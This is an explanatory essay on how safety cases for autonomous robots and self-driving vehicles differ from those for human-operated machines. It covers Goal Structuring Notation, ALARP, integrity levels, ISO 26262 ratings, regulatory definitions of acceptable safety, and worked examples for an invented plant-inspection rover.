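# Safety cases for autonomous robots: what evidence they need and how they differ from cases for human-operated machines

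## What a safety case is and how one works for a machine with an operator

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. It must specify both because a forklift truck, for example, may be acceptably safe in a dry warehouse and dangerous on a wet ramp. Companies that run nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways write safety cases, as do armed forces that fly aircraft, to satisfy themselves and usually a regulator that they know what could go wrong and have controlled it. More recently, engineers have begun to write them for robots that work with no person in control.

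A safety case uses documents such as test reports and risk assessments, and explains why they support the claim that a machine is safe. A test report records what a machine did on particular days. The safety case has to explain why a set of good stops on a clean floor in June is evidence of how the truck will stop in January. A risk assessment is closer to a safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear sites in Great Britain, describes what it expects from a risk assessment in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for its inspectors. The assessment should identify hazards and the people they threaten, estimate likelihood and consequences, and decide whether the existing controls are enough. A safety case includes that material and adds the reasons for believing that the controls will work. The distinction is not always clear in practice. Under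 a companion guide, ONR's *Safety cases*, an ordinary risk assessment is usually enough for routine radiation work with no significant effect on nuclear safety.

A certificate of compliance shows that a product met a standard, but the product may still be unsuitable for the job. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, point out that an engineer can show that a bought-in component "does what it says on the tin", but whether it is safe depends on the system around it.

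### Where safety cases came from

Risktec's *Regulatory reform* traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry and the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. After the chemical accidents at Flixborough in England (1974) and Seveso in Italy (1976), new laws extended the approach to other major hazards. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the disaster made 106 recommendations. The first, which Thompson and Taylor (2018) quote in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, was that the operator of each offshore installation should have to submit a safety case to the regulator.

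These changes were part of a wider move from prescriptive to goal-based regulation. A prescriptive rule fixes a number, such as a dose limit, or a method. A goal-based rule states the required result in general terms and lets the company choose how to achieve it, but the company must show that its choice is good enough. Bishop and colleagues explain the move by the pace of technology. Compliance with an accepted standard is decent evidence of safety where practice is stable and experience long, but where technology changes quickly, an explicit argument can accommodate new ways of reaching the same goal. Autonomous robots have little settled practice to comply with, so their developers mostly have to argue explicitly that the robots are safe.

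An argument can look complete and still be worthless. In September 2006 a fire destroyed the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the RAF's safety case for the Nimrod, which the manufacturers wrote, left 40% of the risks open or badly controlled, including the fatal one. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write it, and few there knew it existed. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable, but he wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would start from what might go wrong instead of from the conclusion that all is well. Regulators are still working on the problem. In June 2026 ONR replaced two older guides with one. Its stated aim, in *Nuclear safety cases reset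 to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), was to return safety cases to their original purpose as working documents for the people who run the plant.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that the safety case must show to be true. ONR's example is that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of radioactive material, in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. Evidence is the facts that support the claim: calculations, test results, operating experience, and data on human performance. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the facts to the claim.

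People tend to skip the argument that links the evidence to the claim. Bishop and colleagues trace their own scheme to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who used "warrant" for the general rule that lets someone pass from particular facts to a conclusion, and "backing" for whatever makes the rule trustworthy. Suppose a forklift stopped in time in every test with a full load. The claim that it will also stop in time with half a load needs a warrant (a lighter truck with the same brakes stops at least as soon), and the backing is mechanics. This warrant is too obvious to need writing down, but doubtful ones are worth including.

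Arguments also differ in strength. Other things being equal, Bishop and colleagues prefer deterministic arguments, such as a formal proof, to probabilistic ones, such as a statistical estimate of reliability. They rank qualitative arguments last, such as appeals to staff skills or compliance with a quality system. The Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* gives nearly the same ranking, with independent review third and staff competence again at the bottom.

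Many authors draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, contains the current definition. The table below lists GSN's six main elements, and its right-hand column gives an example of each for an invented warehouse where a trained driver operates a forklift.

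| Element | Shape | Content | Forklift example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The truck is acceptably safe for moving pallets in this warehouse while people walk there |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the lower goals support the one above | Argue over each known hazard in turn |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Brake test report |
| Context | Lozenge | Information that fixes the scope | Site plan, floor surface, load limit, speed limit |
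| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the authors deliberately leave without support | Only authorised drivers use the truck |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The reason for a choice | The hazards are few and well known, so an argument can take them one by one |

Arrows with solid heads connect a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads connect it to its context, assumptions and justifications. Loops are not allowed, because a goal in a loop would support itself. An assumption applies to everything beneath the element the author attaches it to, so much of the argument can depend on one oval near the top of the page. Even if the brakes are good, the whole forklift argument fails if unauthorised drivers do borrow the truck at night.

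The standard warns that using the notation does not make an argument true. Haddon-Cave says he has seen GSN charts yards long, and that a chart with "the system is safe" at the top can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The Ministry of Defence also notes that a reviewer can check what is on a diagram far more easily than notice what is missing.

### Where the driver carries the argument

The strategy in the forklift example splits the top goal into one lower goal for each hazard: the truck overturns, a load falls, the truck hits someone on foot. The goal for the last of these might read "The risk of the truck striking a person is as low as reasonably practicable". Under it stand three more:

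- The driver notices a person in the truck's path in time.
- The driver judges where that person is going and gives way.
- The truck stops when the driver brakes.

Only the goal about braking concerns the truck, and even then the driver has to press the pedal. Brake tests and maintenance records support that goal well. For the goals about noticing and judging, the evidence would probably be a survey of what the driver can see from the seat, a training record and perhaps a supervisor's notes. Most of the argument therefore depends on evidence of staff competence, which is the lowest-ranked kind.

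Reviewers accept a driving test as evidence that a forklift driver is competent, and they are mostly right to, even though the test covers only a handful of situations in a yard. It does not cover a colleague who crouches behind a pallet, a visitor who walks backwards while talking on the phone, or a smell of burning from under the seat. Everyone assumes that a person who passed the test will cope with these too, because everyone knows roughly what people can do. That knowledge is a very strong warrant in Toulmin's sense, meaning it justifies the step from the evidence to the claim, and no forklift safety case needs to spell it out. The driver also stops for reasons that nobody listed in advance.

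ONR expects a safety case to substantiate its claims about people as well as its claims about engineering. It treats an unsupported claim that an operator will act correctly and in time as a symptom of a poor case. It also counts training requirements and operating instructions among the outputs of a safety case. If the argument about collisions depends on drivers sounding the horn at blind corners, the site has to teach them to do it and check that they do.

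### Hazard, risk, ALARP and SIL

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. The forklift is in a hazardous state when it is moving towards a person and is too close to stop in time. ONR uses the word more broadly, for anything with the potential to harm people, which would include the forklift itself. The narrower sense is more useful for design because engineers can ask what puts the machine into the hazardous state and what gets it out. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity.

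The phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) in the collision goal is the everyday name for a legal test. British employers must keep reducing risk until the money, time and trouble needed for a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This reading goes back to the 1949 court case *Edwards v National Coal Board*. ONR summarises the test in two questions: what more could the company do, and why should it not do it? Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant.

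Let *B* be the money value of the harm that a measure would prevent and *C* its cost. The company may decline the measure only if *C* > *kB*, where *k* is a factor greater than 1 that gives extra weight to safety. The law does not set a value for *k*. John Locke, a former head of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, suggested values at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They were up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public about 2 where the risk is low and around 10 where it is higher. As a hypothetical example, if *k* = 3 and a warning device would prevent £10,000 worth of expected injury to workers, the company must fit it unless it costs more than £30,000.

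ONR accepts such calculations only as a supplement to a reasoned argument. Often no calculation is necessary, because the company can point to "relevant good practice", meaning the controls known to be good enough in similar circumstances. For forklifts, there are decades of good practice to draw on. In novel circumstances, ONR regards good practice as only a starting point and looks for a more detailed demonstration, and a robot that finds its own way among people is highly novel for workplace machinery.

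Where electronics or software control a hazard, engineers also need a reliability target. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each a band of permitted failure rates.

| SIL | Function in demand at most once a year: chance of failure on each demand | Function in demand more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
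| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A function that runs continuously at SIL 2 may therefore fail dangerously once every 114 to 1,140 years of operation. The level applies to a single safety function, such as a circuit that limits the truck's speed while the mast is up, not to the whole machine. Besides a low failure rate, the standard requires the function to meet requirements for redundancy and for the quality of the design process. The standard covers electrical, electronic and programmable equipment, so the driver's eyes and judgement have no SIL, although the collision argument depends mainly on them.

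### From automatic machines to autonomous ones

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) calls a system autonomous if it can operate independently of human control, and describes its operation as a cycle of four steps. The system senses its surroundings, for example by measuring air pressure with a barometer. It understands them by deriving something more abstract from the measurements, such as altitude from air pressure, corrected for the weather. The measured and derived properties together form its model of the world. The system uses this model to decide on a course of action, and then it acts. The action changes the surroundings or the system's place in them, and the cycle starts again. A forklift driver follows the same cycle by looking, recognising a colleague, judging which way the colleague will turn, and braking.

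By this definition autonomy is not new. McDermid and colleagues give the Docklands Light Railway in London as an example and note that such systems have good safety records. But barriers restrict access to the tracks and a signalling system controls the trains' movements, so a train needs to interpret very little of its surroundings. The designers removed the hardest part of the driver's work by simplifying the railway, so they did not have to build a machine that could do it.

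A robot in an open setting has no such help. Its surroundings are complex and changing, and it can observe only part of them. Its task is also vague. McDermid and colleagues note that a person driving from York to London will "fill in" the details on the way, but a robot's developers must settle them beforehand or leave them to a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. They argue that established safety engineering still applies but needs additions, including an argument pattern for autonomous systems that the University of York has published. They concede that their approach is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs.

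An invented example, with purely illustrative figures, shows the difficulty. A rover patrols an industrial plant on its own while people work there. Like the forklift, it can hit someone on foot, and no fence keeps people out of its way. It has no driver, so its sensors, software and brakes must detect people, judge the danger and stop the rover, tasks that the forklift's safety case leaves to the driver.

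## What changes in the argument when no person is in control

A forklift driver does at least five jobs that someone or something else must do when a rover works without a driver. The driver perceives people and obstacles, fills in the details of vague instructions, notices things nobody planned for, recovers when something breaks, and is accountable if someone gets hurt. The rover's safety case has to explain how each job will be done, whereas the forklift's relies on what readers already know about people.

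The table below gives a suggested claim and some evidence to replace each job. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which engineers design the robot to work on its own, such as the rover's routes, floor surfaces and lighting. The minimum-risk condition is the safest state the robot can reach when it cannot continue its task, which for the rover usually means standing still somewhere out of the way.

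| Operator's job | Claim that has to replace it | Evidence for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | The robot detects people and obstacles early enough throughout its operating domain | Sensor tests in glare, dust and rain; results of learned components on data they did not train on |
| Filling in vague goals | The written requirements cover what the robot must do and must avoid while it carries out its task | Operating scenarios that people who know the site have reviewed; an analysis of each kind of decision the robot takes |
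| Noticing the unexpected | The robot recognises that it has left its operating domain and responds safely | Trials that push the robot over the edge of the domain; records of surprises in earlier trials |
| Recovering from faults | No single fault stops the robot from reaching a minimum-risk condition in time | Tests in which engineers cause faults on purpose; measured stopping times |
| Answering for the outcome | A named person or company is responsible for what the robot does and can reconstruct it afterwards | Contracts and lists of duties; event logs |

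A driving examiner tests a person's perception and judgement together. For a robot, McDermid and colleagues analyse the two separately. They look first for errors in the robot's model of the world that could lead to a dangerous decision, and then for decisions that would be wrong even if the model were perfect. For example, the rover might fail to detect a fitter kneeling beside a valve, or it might detect the fitter but drive past at full speed, only a hand's breadth away. Better cameras would not prevent the second error.

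A robot told to "patrol the plant" may drive too close to a kneeling fitter because the instruction does not mention fitters. A human guard would know to keep clear without being told. According to McDermid and colleagues, the most fundamental difficulty with autonomous systems is that they make decisions without the understanding of context that people acquire as they grow up. The safety case has to argue that the engineers have specified enough of what a human guard would already know.

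A human operator usually keeps a machine inside the environment that its safety case covers. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the example of a pilot, who is supposed to stay out of extreme weather. An autonomous robot has to enforce its own limits. It must not start outside its operating domain, and it must cope when conditions change during a task, for example when heavy rain falls despite a sunny forecast. Recognising that it has reached a limit can be harder than stopping. If few people in the training data wore yellow, a learned component may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person, and the robot will have no sign that it has encountered something new.

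This difficulty changes the argument near the top. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), the University of York's guidance for whole robots, splits the main claim into one that the robot is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating domain and another that it remains sufficiently safe outside it. The forklift case has no claim about operation outside its domain, because everyone assumes that the driver would see the wet ramp and stay off it. The guidance also calls for separate arguments that the engineers have defined the domain well enough and have found the hazardous scenarios, both of which a forklift case would normally treat as settled.

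Recovery from faults changes too. Many electronic functions in cars respond to a fault by switching themselves off. Schildbach (2018) points out in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that this is no longer safe once the car drives itself. The car still has a driver if a lane-keeping aid shuts down, but a self-driving system that shuts down leaves a moving car with nobody in charge. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), such a system needs backups across most of its elements, so that no single fault keeps it from reaching a minimum-risk condition.

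Finally, an operator can take the blame when a machine is at fault. Koopman and Widen borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who shields a faulty system in this way. A robot with no operator has no such person, so the company has to settle beforehand who is responsible for its behaviour. Engineers can supply logs of what the robot did, but responsibility has to be assigned through contracts and law.

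### How removing the driver changes a car's rating

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures of electronic systems, includes a rating of how much a safety argument relies on the driver. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries); exposure, from E0 (the situation almost never arises) to E4 (it arises very frequently); and controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Together the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. ASILs and the SILs of IEC 61508 are different scales.

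Schildbach describes adding the three numbers as a shortcut for finding the level. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is lower, or any number is zero, ordinary quality management is enough. The rows below apply the rule to an invented steering fault that pulls a car towards oncoming traffic on a kind of road it uses every day.

| Situation | S | E | C | Sum | Level |
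|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driver easily corrects the steering | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| No driver, and nobody else can prevent the harm | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| No driver, but other road users can normally avoid the car | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| No driver, and a speed so low that injuries are at most moderate | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | ASIL B |

The first two rows have the same fault, road and possible injuries, but without a driver the rating rises from ASIL B to ASIL D. For the 2011 edition of the standard, Schildbach gives the permitted rate of dangerous random hardware failures as one per 10 million hours at ASIL B and one per 100 million hours at ASIL D, so without a driver these failures may occur only a tenth as often.

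A component also inherits the highest level of any requirement it helps to meet, so brakes and steering designed for a car with a driver may need a new analysis when a computer takes over. This is likely to raise costs, according to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*. However, the standard allows two sufficiently independent parts to share a requirement, each at a lower level, if either could meet it alone.

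Schildbach expects controllability to rise to C3 in general from automation level 3, at which the car does all the driving in some conditions. That is a sensible starting assumption, but C3 is not automatic, because ISO 26262 defines controllability in terms of the timely reactions of the "persons involved". These can include passengers and people near the vehicle, such as a cyclist who may swerve or an oncoming driver who may brake. Limiting the harm can also lower the rating, as the last row of the table shows, and is probably more useful for a rover that can move slowly. ISO 26262 does not apply to industrial rovers, but the same reasoning does.

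A company whose safety case relies on other people's reactions has to show that they will react in time. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) quote a narrower definition of controllability, which mentions only the driver, and propose two measures for vehicles without a driver. One of these, "predictability", is close to what the company has to show. It measures how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's behaviour before they have to commit to a response. The evidence would come from studies with human observers.

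"Transferability" is the vehicle's ability to hand control to a backup system and reach a minimum-risk condition before the fault causes harm, without creating new hazards. Shinde and colleagues grade it from T0 (a seamless handover) to T3 (no workable backup), and compare the grade that the design promises with the grade that tests support:

Δ*T* = *T*(achievable) − *T*(designed)

A company might claim grade T1 for a truck's backup system when tests support only T3 on a stretch of road with no free hard shoulder. Then Δ*T* = 2, and the company may not rely on the backup there unless it changes the design or takes that road out of the operating domain. If Δ*T* = 1, it can also qualify the claim or carry out more tests. This comparison is useful because it ties the claim to particular faults and places. But Shinde and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for the grades, and they offer the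 scheme as a supplement for standards bodies to consider. Half of the research team works for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

The rating method in force is still the one in the second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). In March 2026, ISO listed the vocabulary part of the third edition as a working draft. In its blog post *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), Omnex, a firm that sells training in such standards, expects the third edition to be published in the second quarter of 2028 and lists the validation of machine learning among the gaps the committees need to fill.

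ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions and expressly excludes how well a system performs when nothing is broken, so even a perfect ASIL D system might fail to detect a pedestrian. That limit was reasonable while a person was watching the road. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise because the specification is incomplete or the technology falls short. Koopman and Widen note that it still rests on the assumption that engineers can make the specification complete enough before release. They doubt this for public roads, where much of the risk may come from a great many hazards that are each very rare.

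### What regulators' representatives were asked in Manchester

On 2 September 2024, representatives of six British regulatory and assurance bodies met researchers and engineers at the University of Manchester. The six bodies were the Health and Safety Executive, ONR, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the Environment Agency and the Civil Aviation Authority. One question they discussed was whether and how the assurance case for an autonomous robot should differ from traditional safety cases for human-operated systems. An assurance case has the same structure as a safety case but can also argue for other properties, such as security. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of discussion groups that each considered an inspection robot.

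The rail group considered a wheeled robot that patrols beside the track and looks for landslips and overgrown vegetation. It wanted the case to show that the robot will not stray into areas where trains run, and asked for high-integrity collision avoidance. The group also raised trespassers and theft, and noted that human-operated systems can often handle such outside factors better. A robot that meets a trespasser has to respond sensibly, but there is no established standard for what a sensible response is.

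The nuclear group gave more restrained advice for a robot that photographs a room containing radioactive material. It recommended limiting the safety claims about autonomy to the parts that are autonomous, using proven technology, and having hardware that compensates for software errors. It also warned that if the robot's estimate of its own position is wrong, it may miss part of the inspection, and nobody will know that the pictures are incomplete.

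The underwater group considered two robots that grip the poles of a pier to test whether the poles are sound, a job that divers do now. It asked for evidence that the robots can interpret changing conditions without human oversight, both inshore and offshore, and that their performance does not get worse over many repetitions. It also wanted the safety case to address accountability for failures. The drone group considered an aircraft that finds and sprays fires. It thought that autonomy reduces human error but adds the risk of bad machine decisions, so the case has to cover unsafe behaviour even when nothing on the drone has broken.

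All four groups wanted the cases to differ, but this is weak evidence. Abeywickrama and colleagues kept the bodies anonymous, merged the answers by robot and gave no counts, so readers cannot tell whether a point came from a regulator, an academic or an engineer, or whether anyone disagreed. The regulators' prepared talks dealt with other questions, and no body adopted the answers as policy. Some of the discussions were led by the organisers, who run a research programme on assurance for autonomous robots. Several of the demands, such as cybersecurity and the safe disposal of batteries, would also apply to many human-operated machines. The workshop produced a reasonable list of things to check, but it cannot establish what British regulators require.

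### Keeping the method and adding to it

McDermid and colleagues would keep established safety engineering and add to it. A robot's brakes wear out like any others, and a single broken wire can disable the robot, so engineers still have to look for single points of failure and remove them or limit their effects. The guidance by Hawkins and colleagues is one addition to that engineering. They assume that engineers already run a conventional safety process, tracing requirements from the whole robot down to its components and looking for common-cause failures, where one cause defeats two protections that were supposed to fail independently.

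Two good reasons for this position are that it keeps what engineers and regulators already know how to check, and that people have used parts of it. The York group's method for learned components, AMLAS, has supported safety arguments for a satellite system that detects wildfires, and an independent team applied it to an emergency brake that protects pedestrians. There is less evidence for the method for whole robots, as McDermid and colleagues acknowledged in 2024. The July 2026 edition of the guidance still refers readers to planned case studies for fuller examples.

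A critic could say that the York approach organises the argument but leaves out the hardest part, which is defining "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues take that definition as an input and explain why it is difficult to supply. People may not tolerate the same risk from a robot as from an equivalent machine with an operator, and somebody has to weigh the new risks a robot brings against its benefits. The guidance does leave a place in the diagram for a separate argument that the chosen definition is acceptable, and McDermid and colleagues describe a companion method for arguing about ethics, whose results feed into the safety requirements. These give a company a place to justify its definition, but they do not tell it what the definition should be.

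### Resting the claim on conventional parts

In *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, Anderson and Dennis (2023) argue that a robot does not always need new protective measures just because it is autonomous. Their example is a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel and might collide with the pond's structure or contents. They start with this hazard and ask what would control it. In one of their two designs, a simple guard cuts power to the propellers on contact. The other relies on a controller whose rules engineers can verify mathematically.

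The guard makes the safety case much easier because the argument about collisions depends only on switches and relays, which engineers have analysed for decades. It doesn't depend on the machine learning that the robot may use to recognise objects and plan its route. Anderson and Dennis also value the early hazard analysis because it can show that a proposed safety system is excessive or unnecessary. If the worst collision would do little harm, proving that the robot's image recognition is reliable may be wasted effort. This approach suits a nuclear site, where accidents can be severe but the surroundings are usually well controlled.

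The approach works only if some simple action makes the robot safe. Cutting the power is fairly safe for a boat on a still pond but not for a drone over a crowd, and a car that stops dead on a motorway creates a new hazard. For the plant rover, a bumper that cuts the motor might be enough if the rover is light and slow, but a heavy rover could injure someone before it stops. Stopping also loses some of the benefit of autonomy, because a more capable robot might have steered around the obstacle. Anderson and Dennis accept this, and they say that a gap remains wherever the autonomy itself has to support the safety claim. In 2023 they thought the guard could be used straight away, but they found no tools mature enough for building the verified controller.

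Their safety case has not been tested in a real deployment. The robot is hypothetical, so parts of the case are placeholders for documents that do not exist. ONR and the operator of the Sellafield nuclear site did comment on the case. The nuclear group at the Manchester workshop gave similar advice about proven technology and limited claims. This is not independent support, because Dennis helped organise the workshop and lead its discussions, and the description of the nuclear robot there cites her paper with Anderson.

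### Widening the meaning of acceptable safety

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, think that the definition of safety has to change. They base much of their case on what robotaxis did in San Francisco, where the fire department reported 74 incidents in which they interfered with emergency work. Often the vehicle had stopped because it could not handle the situation, which was cautious by its own standards but obstructed fire engines. In another incident, a robotaxi braked but hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. After stopping, it lost track of her. It then pulled over to the side of the road, which normally reduces risk, but she was trapped underneath.

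Koopman and Widen conclude that an autonomous vehicle must handle four things that drivers used to handle. It must cope with a world that nobody can describe completely; enforce its own operating limits; fit in with fire crews, road works and other traffic that its designers do not control; and respect legal and ethical limits. A calculation of total risk can miss breaches of those legal and ethical limits. They imagine a system that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. With invented figures, 100 deaths, including 20 pedestrians, would become 50 deaths, including 40 pedestrians. Pedestrians would have every reason to object despite the lower total.

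Under one proposal, a system would be acceptable only if a safety case shows that it meets a set of safety constraints. Low total risk would be one constraint. Others might cap the risk a particular group faces, or forbid the vehicle to roll through stop signs even if a study showed that doing so reduced rear-end collisions. The proposal would also drop the words "given environment" from the definition of a safety case, since a robot has to behave acceptably wherever it is.

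UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, addresses some of these changes. It is goal-based, so the company states in its safety case what level of risk is acceptable and has to support both that choice and the claim that the product achieves it. The standard includes long lists of prompts covering things the company might overlook. Its definition of "loss" includes damage to property and the environment and the death of animals. It also strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole product, whereas car makers usually judge hazards one at a time. If a company accepts 200 separate hazards at one death per 100 million hours each, and the risks add, the total is one death per 500,000 hours. After release, UL 4600 requires the company to track measures of safety performance and feed what it learns back into the design.

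UL 4600 gives companies enough freedom to choose an undemanding definition of "acceptable". Koopman and Widen would require the safety case to meet constraints that come from outside the company. But somebody would have to decide which groups get a constraint and what happens when two constraints conflict. The list of possible losses is also very long. Koopman and Widen's includes the harm robotaxis might do by drawing passengers away from safer public transport, which seems more a matter for a city council than for a safety engineer. They concede that designers cannot assess every such effect in advance, and suggest turning some of the effects into rules of behaviour, such as leaving the traffic lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby. They also acknowledge that human drivers make all the mistakes they describe, and that nobody has definitively shown that the interference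 with fire crews injured anyone.

The rover could raise the same problem on a small scale. Suppose it detects a fault and stops as designed, hitting nobody but blocking a fire exit. A safety engineer who follows the York guidance could list a blocked exit as a hazardous scenario without a new definition of safety. Koopman and Widen expect this kind of reply, and answer that a company that mainly wants cheap compliance will read a definition as narrowly as it can, so the wider meaning has to be in the standard itself.

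## Setting the safety target, the operating limits and the hazards

Engineers on a project have to decide what "acceptably safe" means before they can judge whether their evidence is enough, whatever the standards eventually say. Four definitions are in common use. British workplace law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so that test applies to a rover in a British plant. The other three come from rules and debates about self-driving cars: the car poses no "unreasonable risk", it is as safe as a competent and careful human driver, or it causes fewer injuries than human drivers do.

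A hypothetical accident shows how much the definitions differ. A child runs out from behind a parked van, and a self-driving car brakes at once but hits her. No human driver could have stopped in time. A second sensor mounted low on the car would have detected her feet under the van.

| Definition | What the developer has to show | Is this accident acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP | Reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it is worth | Only if fitting the sensor to every car would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent |
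| No unreasonable risk | The remaining risk is one that the authority accepts | It depends on what the authority counts as unreasonable |
| Competent and careful driver | The car is at least as safe as such a person | Yes, because such a driver would have hit her too |
| Fewer injuries than people cause | Injuries per mile go down | Yes, as long as the total stays lower |

"Unreasonable risk" is the vaguest of the four. It is the statutory standard for motor vehicle safety in the United States, and Consumer Reports (2026) notes that the regulator decides what is unreasonable mainly by using its powers over defects and breaches of the rules. A manufacturer may therefore find out where the limit is only after its cars are on the road. The UN's draft regulation on automated driving combines this definition with another. It requires manufacturers to demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable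 risk, and UN News (2026) reports that the system must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The draft will count as adopted in early 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, according to the United Nations (2026).

### The competent and careful driver

The British government explains why it prefers this standard in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier consulted on three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but were divided on the rest. The government chose the first option, arguing that a careful and competent driver is safer than the average one because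 the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

There is no agreed definition of this driver. For one type of system, the Dutch vehicle authority takes it to mean someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Draft UN guidance leaves the definition to the manufacturer, which has to explain how it applied the concept. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the manufacturer may compare the car with a reference driver, a description of good driving behaviour, or both. The British draft describes good driving behaviour through ten principles, such as "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively". ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements to go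 with it.

The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles will collectively be as safe as such drivers. A driving test relies on the same inference, supported by what everyone knows about people. That knowledge does not apply to a new automated driving system, which may behave perfectly in every test and still fail to recognise a child in a dinosaur costume, so the inference needs separate evidence.

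A numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, would avoid the inference, but the government decided against one. British trials are too small to yield statistically significant results in the near future, accident records are unreliable in some areas, and collisions can be counted only after the vehicle is in use. These are good reasons not to make a number the only condition for approval, but weaker reasons to leave numbers out of a developer's own safety case, where even an uncertain figure can show which claims the safety argument depends on most.

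### When the average improves and one group loses

Koopman and Widen's imagined system, which halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, passes the test of "fewer injuries than people cause". It might also pass the competent-driver test if the developer compares only total injuries per mile, but it would fail if the developer had to compare encounters with pedestrians separately. In its reply to the British government, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) similarly warned that aggregate comparisons can hide important differences, since human driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

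Hawkins and colleagues describe a proposal to judge a car in specific scenarios instead of on its overall average, which should help to spread the risk fairly. The British draft has a principle against "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The accompanying explanation is stricter, stating that the overall improvement should not make any group less safe. Under the principle's wording, a developer could argue that a small increase in risk for cyclists is proportionate to a large gain for everyone else. ALARP protects groups only indirectly, because it requires each risk to be as low as reasonably practicable but does not compare one group's share with another's.

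The people who decide that a risk is acceptable are often not the ones exposed to it. Hawkins and colleagues note that car engineers decide what is acceptable on behalf of passengers and other road users, and conclude that developers should record and communicate the basis for the decision. In a plant, this would mean telling the fitters and cleaners what safety target the company has chosen for the rover, and preferably consulting them before choosing it.

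### A target for the rover

Suppose the company sets a target of at most one injurious collision per million operating hours. Suppose also that the rover encounters people five times an hour. These figures are illustrative. In a million hours it will have five million encounters, so the permitted chance of injury in each is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1,000,000 × 5) = 0.0000002

or at most 2 in 10 million encounters. A rover that ran day and night would reach a million hours after about 114 years, but a fleet of 100 would get there in under 14 months.

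The target is an average, so the rover can meet it even if harm shifts onto one group of people. Suppose one encounter in ten is with a fitter kneeling at a valve, and the rover never injures anyone else. The fitters then account for 500,000 encounters in a million hours, and the target still permits one injury among them. That is a rate of 2 injuries per million encounters, ten times the average. To prevent this, the company could apply the limit of 2 in 10 million separately to encounters with kneeling people.

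Meeting the target does not satisfy ALARP either. A rover that exactly meets it would injure 0.088 people on average over ten years of continuous operation. If the company values an average injury at £50,000, a sensor that halves the risk would prevent about £2,200 of harm over that period. John Locke suggested multiplying the value of the harm prevented by up to 3 for workers. Using a factor of 3, the company should fit the sensor unless it costs more than about £6,600. It should therefore buy a £1,000 sensor even though the rover already meets its target.

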